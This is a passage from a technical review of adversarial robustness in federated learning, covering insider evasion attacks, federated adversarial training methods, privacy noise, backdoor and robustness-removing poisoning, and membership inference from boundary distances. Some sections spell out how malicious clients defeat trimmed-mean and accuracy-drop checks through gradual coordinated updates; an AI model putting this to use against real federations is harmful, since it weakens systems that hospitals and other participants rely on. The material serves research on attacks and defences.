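The one-step attack took about a thirtieth of the time of 40-step PGD, not counting the work done during training, but the comparison heavily favours the one-step attack. PGD moved each pixel value by 0.001 per step, so it could cover at most 0.04 in 40 steps. It started from a random point up to 0.05 away in either direction, so a value that started at the far end of that range could not return to its original level. The stored perturbation could fill the whole budget before the final attack began. In a separate test of step sizes, Darzi and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best. The stored perturbation still helped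 at that step size, most clearly on the glioma scans, and this result is better evidence that earlier global models contain something useful to an attacker.

The attacker must have the image during training, because the stored perturbation is specific to that image. A hospital could prepare perturbations for scans it already holds, but not for scans of next year's patients.

Most of the alterations that fooled the attacker's own model also fooled the other clients' models. For 40-step PGD, the share was 83.7% for meningioma, 74.9% for glioma and 79.9% for lymph node tissue. When the attacker used perturbations stored over ten rounds, the shares rose to 84.2%, 82.3% and 86.9%. But for FGSM, a single-step attack, the share for lymph node tissue fell from 90.7% to 86.0% with stored perturbations. Darzi and colleagues report that the noise added for differential privacy made attacks less effective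 on the other clients than on the attacker itself, but they consider it an unreliable defence.

Neither study tests an outside attacker, so they show that insiders succeed but not how much being an insider helps. Both also count any changed prediction as a success. The glioma model was wrong on 38% of unaltered scans, so some of the changes may have corrected errors.

### Personalised models compared with central training

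More recent studies reach different conclusions about whether personalisation protects clients. *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Fan and Chen, 2026) reports, based on theory and experiments on several datasets, that models trained with common personalised methods are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than centrally trained models. It proposes a defence that adds random noise to inputs and makes two changes to the training objective.

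Fan and Chen's findings and those of Kim and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two groups use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compare personalised models with a shared model that the attacker holds in full, while Fan and Chen compare them with centralised learning. A personalised client can be safer than a client with a shared model and still be more exposed than the user of a centrally trained model.

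Xiong and colleagues also report results for a central model, which they treat as an upper limit for their defence. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the central version of one network, VGG11, kept 93% to 95% accuracy under their attacks, and the defended federated version kept 80% to 85%. The gap was much wider on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the central version kept 85% to 93% and the federated version 46% to 62%. The other network, WideResNet, showed almost no gap on CIFAR-10. Xiong and colleagues do not describe what the attacker knew about the central model, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from an insider's knowledge and how much from the effect of federated training on the model itself.

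Their undefended federated models kept less than 1% accuracy when one client attacked another, compared with 13% for FedEM in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. FedProx penalizes clients for moving away from the global model, which probably keeps their models more alike than FedEM's. The attacks on the FedProx models also ran for 100 steps instead of ten. Kim and colleagues found that extra steps lowered accuracy for both shared and FedEM models, so some of FedEM's 13% may be due to the shorter attack.

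## Whether federated training leaves samples nearer the boundary

Federated training and central training produce different models from the same data. If the federated model's decision boundary is closer to the samples, every attacker benefits, including one with no role in training. Some researchers who compared the two models found the federated one more robust, while others found it less robust or equally robust. They attacked each model at a single strength, so their results are only indirect evidence about boundary distances.

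### Equal fragility on images, mixed results on energy data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, trained central and federated models on six image datasets and attacked them with 40-step PGD. The L-infinity budget ranged from 0.031, about 8/255, for colour photographs to 0.3 for MNIST. The federated models were less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, for example, their accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 94.3% for the central models. Zhang and colleagues report that both kinds of model had zero accuracy under attack, and conclude that federated models are as fragile as central ones.

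As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, these budgets were too large to tell the models apart. None of the models had adversarial training, so the attack could succeed on nearly every sample.

Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, conclude that attacks affect federated models more than centrally trained ones. The clients were 19 households in London, Ontario, with three years of hourly electricity readings. Each model classifies a day as normal or abnormal from its 24 readings. The researchers created the abnormal days by setting one or two readings to zero, or by raising or lowering them by 50% to 150%. They trained an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a transformer both centrally and with federated learning, then attacked every test sample with FGSM and ten-step PGD. The success rate is the share of samples whose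 prediction changed.

| Model | Training | Accuracy without attack | FGSM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Central | 95.7% | 49.4% | 86.8% |
| LSTM | Federated | 91.6% | 53.0% | 78.6% |
| Transformer | Central | 96.2% | 61.2% | 82.0% |
| Transformer | Federated | 86.7% | 71.1% | 76.2% |

In Telila and colleagues' figures, FGSM succeeded more often on the federated models, but PGD, the stronger attack, succeeded more often on the central models. They nevertheless write that both attacks succeeded more often on the federated models.

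The success rate also counts changed predictions that correct an error. Because there are only two classes, the number of corrections can be calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack. Under FGSM, corrections made up about 9 of the 71 points for the federated transformer and about 2 of the 61 for the central one. Without them, the rates are about 62 and 59, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 3.

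The two attacks also had different budgets. The published PGD algorithm does not limit the total perturbation, so ten steps of 0.5 can move a reading by 5.0, ten times as far as FGSM. An abnormal day in this dataset is a day with altered readings, so a large perturbation can turn a normal day into an abnormal one, which the model would be right to flag. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that federated training leaves samples nearer the boundary.

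### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Li and colleagues argue that a central model may do better under attack only because it is more accurate without one. They therefore compared the models after stopping central and federated training early, at about the same accuracy on unaltered images, and again after full training. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy without an attack, then under white-box PGD. "Adversarial" marks models with adversarial training.

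| Model | Central, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Central, fully trained | Federated, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 90.2 / 0.01 | 90.3 / 0.05 | 95.2 / 0.40 | 92.3 / 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, adversarial | 81.2 / 23.27 | 80.1 / 36.44 | 89.5 / 46.09 | 81.1 / 39.11 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 75.1 / 1.24 | 75.1 / 3.68 | 82.4 / 0.35 | 76.8 / 3.98 |
| CIFAR-10, small network, adversarial | 73.2 / 20.89 | 72.9 / 25.50 | 76.8 / 28.92 | 72.9 / 24.35 |
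| ImageNet200, ResNet-50 | 55.1 / 3.68 | 55.0 / 13.42 | 65.8 / 8.41 | 60.6 / 15.68 |
| ImageNet200, ResNet-50, adversarial | 50.0 / 31.20 | 50.2 / 38.31 | 55.6 / 32.84 | 54.9 / 41.13 |

The federated model does better under attack in all six pairs that stopped training early, but in only three of the six fully trained pairs. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the federated model leads by 13 points when training stops early but trails by 7 when fully trained.

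This reversal probably arises because early stopping halted the two models at different stages of training. After the stopping point, the central model's accuracy under attack rose from 23.27% to 46.09%, while the federated model's rose by less than three points. Only the federated model had nearly finished learning when it reached 80%. An operator choosing between the two methods would deploy a finished model, so the fully trained figures are more relevant.

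The results on ImageNet200 don't fit this explanation. The adversarial models trained without early stopping had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 55.6% and 54.9%, yet the federated one was 8 points more accurate under attack. This is the best evidence that federated training can help.

Another way to allow for unequal accuracy is to compare the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. If the attack never corrects an error, this share is the second figure in each cell divided by the first. For the fully trained adversarial ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it is 52% for the central model and 48% for the federated one, so about 4 points of the 7-point gap in accuracy under attack come from the difference in ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet200, the share is 59% for the central model and 75% for the federated one.

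The attack was also weak, with ten steps and no random restarts. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, found that accuracy under attack fell by 10–20% for all their models on one dataset when they used 100 steps and 40 random restarts. If a stronger attack caused a drop that large in only one of the two models being compared, it could erase the leads in the table. Repeating the white-box comparison with AutoAttack, which Li and colleagues used for their transfer experiments, would be a good check.

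The training settings differed as well. Central training used momentum and a step size of 0.01, while federated training used no momentum and a step size of 0.1. The small federated network trained for 600 rounds with 10% of clients in each, so it passed over each CIFAR-10 image about 60 times on average, compared with 200 in central training. Any of these differences could move the boundary even if the data were not split among clients.

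Li and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to averaging. They prove that averaging the predictions of several models lowers the expected squared error on adversarial examples. But the server averages parameters instead of predictions. The proof also assumes fixed adversarial examples, while a white-box attacker would make new ones for the averaged model.

### Federated adversarial training

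In federated adversarial training, which Zizzo and colleagues introduced, a client with a batch of $B$ samples runs PGD on $M$ of them and follows the gradient

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_w \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)\;+\sum_{i=M+1}^{B}\nabla_w \ell(w;\, x_i,\, y_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation within the budget that PGD found for sample $i$. The server averages the resulting updates as usual. A sample closer to the boundary than the budget produces a misclassified example and a high loss, which pushes the boundary away from it. A sample well beyond the budget has less influence, so this training mainly moves the boundary near fragile samples.

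In the first experiment, 51 clients held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. Half of each batch was adversarial. The L-infinity budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Central, no attack | Federated, no attack | Central, under PGD | Federated, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% | 88.7% | 80.4% | 69.4% |
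| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 70.3% | 38.6% | 35.6% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the two models' ordinary accuracies differ by less than a point, but the federated model's accuracy under attack is 11 points lower. This is the opposite of the ImageNet200 result, so neither type of model is consistently more robust when ordinary accuracies match.

Unlike federated averaging, *decentralised* training has no server, and participants exchange parameters directly with their neighbours. In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), models trained this way consistently performed better than centrally trained ones on both clean and adversarial examples. For milder attacks, the decentralised models settled in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters change the loss less. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255 they were not always flatter, so flatness can't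 be the whole explanation. It is unclear whether federated averaging would have the same advantage.

Zizzo and colleagues then tried a more realistic dataset, FE-MNIST, which has handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users. With three clients per round, training failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial. It converged when they used 10% adversarial samples for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the other 2,300. The final model was 72.3% accurate without an attack and 33.7% under attack, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for central adversarial training. Central training also needed to start with fewer adversarial samples, so the users' uneven data cannot be the only cause of the instability.

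The clients did not benefit equally, which the overall figure of 33.7% does not show. Those with higher ordinary accuracy on their own test data also tended to have higher accuracy under attack.

### Damage from non-IID data

Zhang and colleagues measured how much uneven client data harm adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy without an attack fell from 58.0% with IID data to 46.8% with non-IID data, and average accuracy under four attacks fell from 32.0% to 26.8%. Replacing federated averaging with three other aggregation methods made little difference. In another experiment, also labelled non-IID, accuracy without an attack fell to 15.3%, little better than guessing among ten classes. The researchers probably divided the data differently in the two experiments. On one randomly chosen client, accuracy both with and without an attack was lower on classes that were rarer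 in its data.

*CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for the damage. Suppose client A's images are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and client B's are the reverse. For a blurred picture that fits both animals equally well, A's model should assign 90% probability to "cat" and B's should assign 90% to "dog". The two clients are therefore learning different functions, and more data will not make their models agree.

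The example also shows how uneven classes can bring some samples closer to the boundary. To reflect a 90% to 10% split between cats and dogs, client A's model needs a logit gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2, in favour of cats. If the gap changes by 4 per unit of L2 distance, as in the DeepFool example, this moves A's boundary about 0.55 towards the dogs. The dogs that A still classifies correctly are then about 0.55 closer to the boundary, while its cats are further from it.

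CalFAT adds the logarithm of each class's local share, $\log \pi_k$, to client $k$'s logits during training:

$$\ell = -\log \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(f(x+\delta) + \log \pi_k\big).$$

The added term accounts for the local proportions, so the network does not have to learn them. Chen and colleagues prove that the local models then converge to the same parameters as the amount of data grows, if images of each class follow the same distribution at every client.

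On CIFAR-10 with very uneven classes, CalFAT had 64.7% accuracy without an attack, compared with 47.0% for ordinary federated adversarial training. Its accuracy was 4.4 points higher under 20-step PGD (31.1% against 26.7%), but only 0.4 points higher under AutoAttack (22.9% against 22.5%). Most of the images that only CalFAT classifies correctly therefore seem to be close enough to the boundary for an attack within the budget to get them misclassified. Comparing the methods under PGD alone can also overstate the gain in robustness.

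*RobQFL* (2025) applies adversarial training to federated quantum models. On MNIST, its summary measure of robustness fell 49%, from 0.151 to 0.077, when the researchers sorted the data by class before dividing them among clients. Adversarial training helped with IID data, but models trained without it did best on the sorted data. The proposed explanation is that each client's adversarial training improves robustness for its own classes, and that these changes partly cancel when the server averages them.

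*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) gives every client some shared IID data to train on with its own, including in the extreme case of one class per client. This requires a pool of data that everyone may see, which hospitals may not have. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses one-step FGSM examples to save computing power, which risks masking gradients. The mask Xiong and colleagues add to federated adversarial training is another recent remedy, though they tested it on transferred examples.

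### DBFAT and its estimate of distance

Zhang and colleagues' method, Decision Boundary based Federated Adversarial Training (DBFAT), comes closer to measuring the robustness of individual samples. During training, each client counts the number of PGD steps, $d_i$, needed to change the prediction for sample $i$. On CIFAR-10, each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.007, so an image whose prediction changes after two steps is at most 0.014 from the boundary in the L-infinity norm.

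The number of PGD steps needed to flip an image is a rough measure of its distance from the boundary. The perturbation can reach the budget of 0.031 by the fifth step, and after that PGD cannot move any farther from the original image. An image that flips at the ninth step may be no farther from the boundary than one that flips at the fifth, even if its adversarial example was harder to find.

DBFAT turns the counts into weights within each batch of $m$ samples:

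$$\rho_i = 1-\frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j}.$$

For four images that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The loss for one sample is

$$\rho_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f^{\mathrm{loc}}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f^{\mathrm{loc}}(x_i+\delta_i)\,\big\|\,f^{\mathrm{glo}}(x_i)\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f^{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the client's model during training, and $f^{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the global model after the last aggregation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. This second term, the regulariser, pulls the local prediction for the altered image towards the global prediction for the original, with a strength set by $\beta$. It is meant to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy, since the global model has learned from all the clients' data.

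The table compares DBFAT with the best of the other adversarial training methods in each column. The other methods include TRADES and AVMixup, two variants designed to lose less ordinary accuracy.

| Data | Best other, no attack | DBFAT, no attack | Best other, AutoAttack | DBFAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 98.6% | 98.9% | 53.7% | 59.4% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 97.9% | 98.0% | 43.8% | 44.3% |
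| CIFAR-10, IID | 70.3% | 72.2% | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 48.2% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 46.6% | 48.3% | 19.5% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet-12, non-IID | 59.6% | 61.4% | 21.9% | 22.1% |

The gain under AutoAttack ranges from 0.2 to 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

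It is also doubtful how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a batch of 50 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step has a weight of 0.996 and one that needs ten has 0.96, so the more fragile image counts only about 4% more. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.2% to 48.4%, and average accuracy under four attacks fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. Removing the regulariser lowered them less, to 51.0% and 26.8%. The published formula can hardly explain why removing the weights had the larger effect, unless the batches were very small or the code rescaled the weights.

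Every client that uses DBFAT computes a rough distance to the decision boundary, as a step count, for each of its training samples. Averaging these counts by client and class would take almost no extra work and would show whose samples lie closest to the boundary.

### Local differential privacy

With local differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its data or updates before sharing anything. A mechanism $\mathcal{M}$ has this property with privacy parameter $\kappa$ if

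$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x)=v] \leq e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x')=v]$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $v$. A smaller $\kappa$ means more noise and more privacy.

Han, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, added such noise to the clients' data for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked the trained models with FGSM. With more noise, and so more privacy, robustness first rose and then fell.

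Robustness was measured as the inverse of the average KL divergence between the predictions for the original and altered images. A model that has learned little may give all ten classes a probability near 10% for every image. Its predictions then hardly change under attack, so it scores as very robust, even though a tiny perturbation may be enough to change the top class. The results therefore do not show how the noise affected the samples' distances from the decision boundary.

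Han and colleagues also prove that local differential privacy is equivalent to adversarial robustness as they define it. The proof largely restates the inequality above, and it applies to the noisy mechanism. A classifier trained on the noisy data predicts without that noise, so the guarantee does not cover it.

They cite *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) as earlier evidence that privacy noise helps, but that study mainly tests resistance to backdoors, not evasion.

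More evidence exists for DP-SGD, a method for central training that limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds noise to every update. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) shows that DP-SGD changes the shape of the decision boundary. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) finds that robustness decreases at higher noise levels, especially when the limit on gradient size is high. In some settings DP-SGD also masked gradients, which may explain why earlier work found private models more robust. The researchers tested for masking by transferring adversarial examples between private and ordinary models.

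According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences interact, DP-SGD brings training samples closer to the boundary, though some settings can produce robust models. DP-SGD also disproportionately harms under-represented classes, whose samples tend to lie closer to the boundary. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) likewise concludes that models trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust. If the same holds for federated training with local noise, a client that holds most of a rare class would suffer much of the harm.

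### A comparison sample by sample

Robust accuracy at one budget cannot show whether federated training moves all samples closer to the boundary or only those of some clients or classes. Suppose four clients each hold four samples. On the central model, each client's samples lie 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 from the boundary, so robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 100%. The table shows two federated models with the same, lower robust accuracy.

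| Federated model | Distances at clients 1 to 3 | Distances at client 4 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample moves by 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 75% |
| Only client 4 changes | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 75% |

In the first case, each client loses one sample in four. In the second, client 4 loses all its samples and would be better off with the central model.

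To tell these cases apart, researchers would measure the same held-out samples on both models:

1. Train both models on the same data from the same starting parameters, with the same architecture and as many passes over each sample. Tune the optimiser for each method, and save the parameters at several stages so that no conclusion depends on one stopping point.
2. Estimate every sample's distance on both models with the same combination of strong attacks.
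3. For samples that both models classify correctly, compute the ratio $\hat r_{\mathrm{fed}}(x)/\hat r_{\mathrm{cen}}(x)$. Count the samples that only one model gets right separately.
4. Report the distribution of the ratios for each client and class.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and compute the same ratios between pairs of central models. A difference between federated and central training matters only if it exceeds this variation.
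6. Repeat with IID and non-IID divisions of the same data.

In the example above, the first federated model has ratios between 0.67 and 0.83 at every client. The second has ratios of 1 at three clients and between 0.17 and 0.33 at the fourth.

The usual checks for overestimates still apply, and here researchers can also try each perturbation found on one model on the other.

The measurement takes little compute compared with training. Li and colleagues' central CIFAR-10 model needed about 10 million sample gradients, from 200 passes over 50,000 images. Running DDN for 100 iterations on the 10,000 test images takes 2 million gradients for both models together, a fifth as many.

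## How insiders can change boundary distances or learn from them

Insiders can both change boundary distances and learn from them. A malicious client can move the model's boundary during training, and a curious party can use the distances to guess whose data trained the model. All the measurements so far leave out these risks because they assume that the trained model is given and that its boundary distances are harmless.

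### Training that removes robustness

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from fragile samples, but a malicious client can try to move it back. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies clients who want the global model to stay accurate on unaltered inputs but become easy to fool with altered ones. If they succeed, later evasion attacks take less effort.

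A malicious client can replace the global model near the end of training, when the other clients' updates are small. In this attack, it does so by scaling up its own update. With 40 equal clients, for example, it multiplies its intended change by 40. Kim and colleagues tested this with a single attacker in federations of 20 to 50 clients. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. "Under PGD" means ten-step PGD with an L2 budget of 4 for images and 0.1 for the numbers that represent a news article.

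| Dataset | Adversarial training, no perturbation | Adversarial training, under PGD | After unhardening, no perturbation | After unhardening, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 42.7% | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5% | 10.6% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| CelebA | 80.9% | 51.6% | 82.2% | 0.1% |
| Fake News | 72.8% | 38.0% | 78.6% | 5.6% |

Ordinary accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, so a server that monitors only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

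The attacker in this test already had a fragile model to substitute, but a real client would not have one. Kim and colleagues therefore also had a few colluding clients make one by training the robust global model further on their own data until it lost its robustness. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of training among the colluding clients were enough. When there were very few colluders, the fragile model was less accurate on unaltered images because it overfitted their small pool of data.

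Some servers replace the plain average with a rule that limits outliers. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and a median takes the middle value. Both stopped the single exaggerated update. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median, close to the 42.7% without the insider's attack.

The trimmed mean failed against attackers who made smaller changes over many rounds. Kim and colleagues found that robustness declines gradually along the straight line from a robust model's parameters to an ordinary model's, while accuracy on unperturbed inputs stays high. Attackers can therefore move the global model along this line in small steps. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD after 20 rounds of such an attack. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs stayed between 78% and 83%.

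| Malicious clients out of 40 | Share trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 12.1% | 23.7% |

In every row, the attackers outnumber the values that the server trims at each end (two, four, four and eight), so trimming cannot remove all their values when they push a parameter in the same direction. The hybrid rule uses the median in the five of 21 layers where robust and ordinary models differ most, and the trimmed mean in the rest. Using the median in every layer lost only a little robustness until attackers made up more than half of the clients.

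But the server has to compare individual updates to compute a median, which secure aggregation prevents. These rules can also discard useful contributions from honest clients. When only 15 of the 40 clients could make adversarial examples, the trimmed mean and the median gave models that were 14% and 20% less robust than when all clients made them.

As in the study of internal attacks, a single large budget leaves open whether a typical boundary distance fell to 3 or to 0.2.

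### Typical and rare targets

A malicious client may target particular samples. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested poisoning that makes the global model mislabel chosen images without altering them at prediction time. Some targets were typical of the training data, such as all handwritten sevens or green cars, and others were rare, such as sevens with a crossbar or aircraft in the colours of one airline. In each round, 30 of 3,383 clients took part in the digit task and 40 of 100 in the CIFAR-10 task.

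The defence was a norm bound, which limits how far one client can move the parameters in a round:

$$\|w_{t+1}^k - w_t\|_2 \leq B.$$

A loose bound allows exaggerated updates, while a tight one slows honest training. Updates shrink as training converges, so a fixed bound becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues set the bound $B$ to 1.5 times the median update norm in each round, which blocked the attacks on typical samples without slowing training.

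Without a bound, one client could introduce an error on either typical samples or crossed sevens in a single round. Honest clients corrected the error on typical samples within a few rounds, but the error on crossed sevens lasted at least 200 rounds because few honest clients had such digits to train on. With the bound, the single-round attack failed on both.

Despite the bound, an attacker who took part in every round made the model mislabel half of the rare samples, after 75 rounds for crossed sevens and 500 for aircraft. The attacker's success rate on typical samples stayed below 10%. To exceed 50% on typical samples, attackers had to control about 27% of the clients in each round for the digits and 50% for CIFAR-10. Lycklama and colleagues consider continuous participation unlikely in a large cross-device federation, where the server picks clients at random. However, a hospital in a cross-silo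 federation may well take part in every round.

The RoFL system makes norm bounds compatible with secure aggregation. Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update obeys the bound without revealing the update. The bound would probably stop one-round unhardening, which depends on an exaggerated update. The gradual version uses small updates, so a bound might only delay it. Kim and colleagues tested trimmed means and medians, not norm bounds.

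### Following the same samples over rounds

A single measurement at the end of training cannot show that a sample was safer earlier. A server, or a client that receives the model often enough, can measure the same held-out samples every few rounds, and these should include rare ones. In this invented example, the last column gives the boundary distance on a model the server builds without a suspect client's latest update.

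| Sample | Round 150 | Round 160 | Round 170 | Round 170 without the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical seven | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Typical one | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Crossed seven | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The median distance falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the crossed seven's distance falls by almost two thirds. Leaving out the latest update recovers only 0.07 because the earlier updates are still in the model. To undo all the damage, the server would have to return to a saved model and repeat the later rounds without that client.

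A sample's boundary distance can change without an attack. In the toy federation, both clients are honest, yet leaving out client B lowers the distance of the sample (1, 1) from 0.40 to 0.19. The server can leave out randomly chosen clients to learn how much variation is normal. The comparison takes little compute (40,000 gradients for two models, 200 samples and 100 iterations of DDN), but it requires individual updates, so the server cannot make it for single clients under secure aggregation.

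A server that compares accuracy only with the previous round's can miss a gradual decline. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the server skip a round if clean or robust accuracy falls below 90% of its value in the previous round. The paper assumes that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds. Attackers who could do so would pass every check by lowering robust accuracy by just under 10% of its current value each round, which would reduce it from 42.7% to about 5% in 20 rounds. Comparing the current model with one saved before the decline would reveal the loss.

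Tampering can also make distances look larger than they are. Zizzo and colleagues simulated 500 clients, 35% of them malicious, with five clients per round and median aggregation. Malicious clients hold a majority in about 23% of such rounds, which lets them choose the global model. On MNIST, an honestly trained model was 92.0% accurate under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. Two tampered models scored higher, at 95.2% and 94.1%, although the attackers had built a weakness into each.

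Training that inflates the logits masked the first tampered model's gradients, much like multiplying the linear model's parameters by 100. The second tampered model contained a backdoor. For both, 0% of test samples had a certified radius of 0.1, compared with 91.4% for the honest model. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 1/255, the shares were 0% and 41% for the tampered models and 60% for the honest one. A sudden fall in certified accuracy is a good reason to reject an update, although a missing certificate does not prove that a sample is fragile.

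Zizzo and colleagues also designed an attacker who knows which samples the server certifies and adjusts the model so that only those pass. This attack did not produce a working model on CIFAR-10. Keeping the server's tracked samples secret and regularly replacing some of them is still sensible.

Backdoors with a hidden trigger are harder to find. The attacker adds the trigger, a pattern such as a small patch, to an image at prediction time. Lycklama and colleagues found that a pattern made typical images behave like rare ones, so poisoning succeeded despite the norm bound. Suppose a clean image lies at an L2 distance of 1.0 from the nearest boundary, and adding the pattern moves it by 3.0. The backdoor can leave the distance at 1.0, so even a perfect measurement from the clean image would not reveal the backdoor.

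A backdoor trigger smaller than a sample's original distance to the decision boundary reduces the true distance, but an attack used to measure that distance can fail to find the trigger. The MNIST backdoor of Zizzo and colleagues used stripes with an L-infinity norm of 0.1. The true distance is therefore at most 0.1 for any image on which the stripes work, yet PGD with perturbations of up to 0.25 left 94.1% of the images correctly classified.

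### Guessing membership from distance

A model tends to be more confident about the samples it was trained on, and those samples often lie farther from its decision boundary. Membership inference uses such differences to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model predicts how cancer patients respond to a drug, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has cancer.

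The simplest test with boundary distance guesses "member" when

$$\hat r(x) > \tau.$$

To choose the threshold $\tau$, the attacker trains a similar model on data whose membership it knows. A misclassified sample counts as having distance zero, so the test always classifies it as a non-member.

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues estimated boundary distances with the Carlini-Wagner attack when they had full access to the model and with HopSkipJump when they could see only its predicted labels. HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. The label-only version did about as well as earlier membership tests that need the model's confidence in each class. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that members needed larger perturbations than non-members.

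Much of this success comes from the model's ordinary errors. Someone who calls every correctly classified sample a member and every other sample a non-member will be right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

when half of the candidates are members. If training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy 80%, this gives 60% without measuring any distance. Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat this baseline, but on models trained with small datasets, which overfit strongly. All the tests became less successful as the training set grew.

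*Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025) replaces the distance with the number of iterations an attack needs to make an adversarial example. DBFAT clients compute a very similar count for each of their training samples, so those counts may need the same protection as distances.

### Comparing a sample with its neighbours

Some images are easy to classify and lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, tries to remove this effect by shifting the image one pixel up, down, left and right. The shifted copies were presumably not in the training set, so their average distance approximates what the original's would have been without training on it. The score is

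$$s(x) = \hat r(x) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \hat r(x_j),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the shifted copies. Suppose a member has a distance of 0.50 and its copies average 0.35, while an easy non-member has 0.90 and its copies average 0.88. The plain test ranks the non-member as the likelier member. The relative scores, 0.15 and 0.02, put them in the right order.

Errors in measured distances matter more when one distance is subtracted from another. Xu found that HopSkipJump's results depended heavily on the class of its starting image. With one random start, only 107 of 200 samples came within 10% of the smallest distance that any version of the attack found. Starting from every class and dropping the less promising ones along the way raised that number to 199.

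The next table compares the plain test, which uses one random start, with the relative test, which uses starts from many classes. Xu included only correctly classified images, so the models' ordinary errors could not help the tests identify members. The middle columns show the share of members each test finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

| Dataset | Plain, members found | Relative, members found | Plain, AUROC | Relative, AUROC |
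|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 0.629 | 0.715 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.672 | 0.723 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain test ranks a random non-member above a random member about 37% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it finds no more members than chance would. The relative test does better, but its results at the strictest setting, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, are based on very few images. Xu's evaluation sets appear to contain 500 members and 500 non-members, so the 1.4% of CIFAR-10 members it finds at that setting would be seven images.

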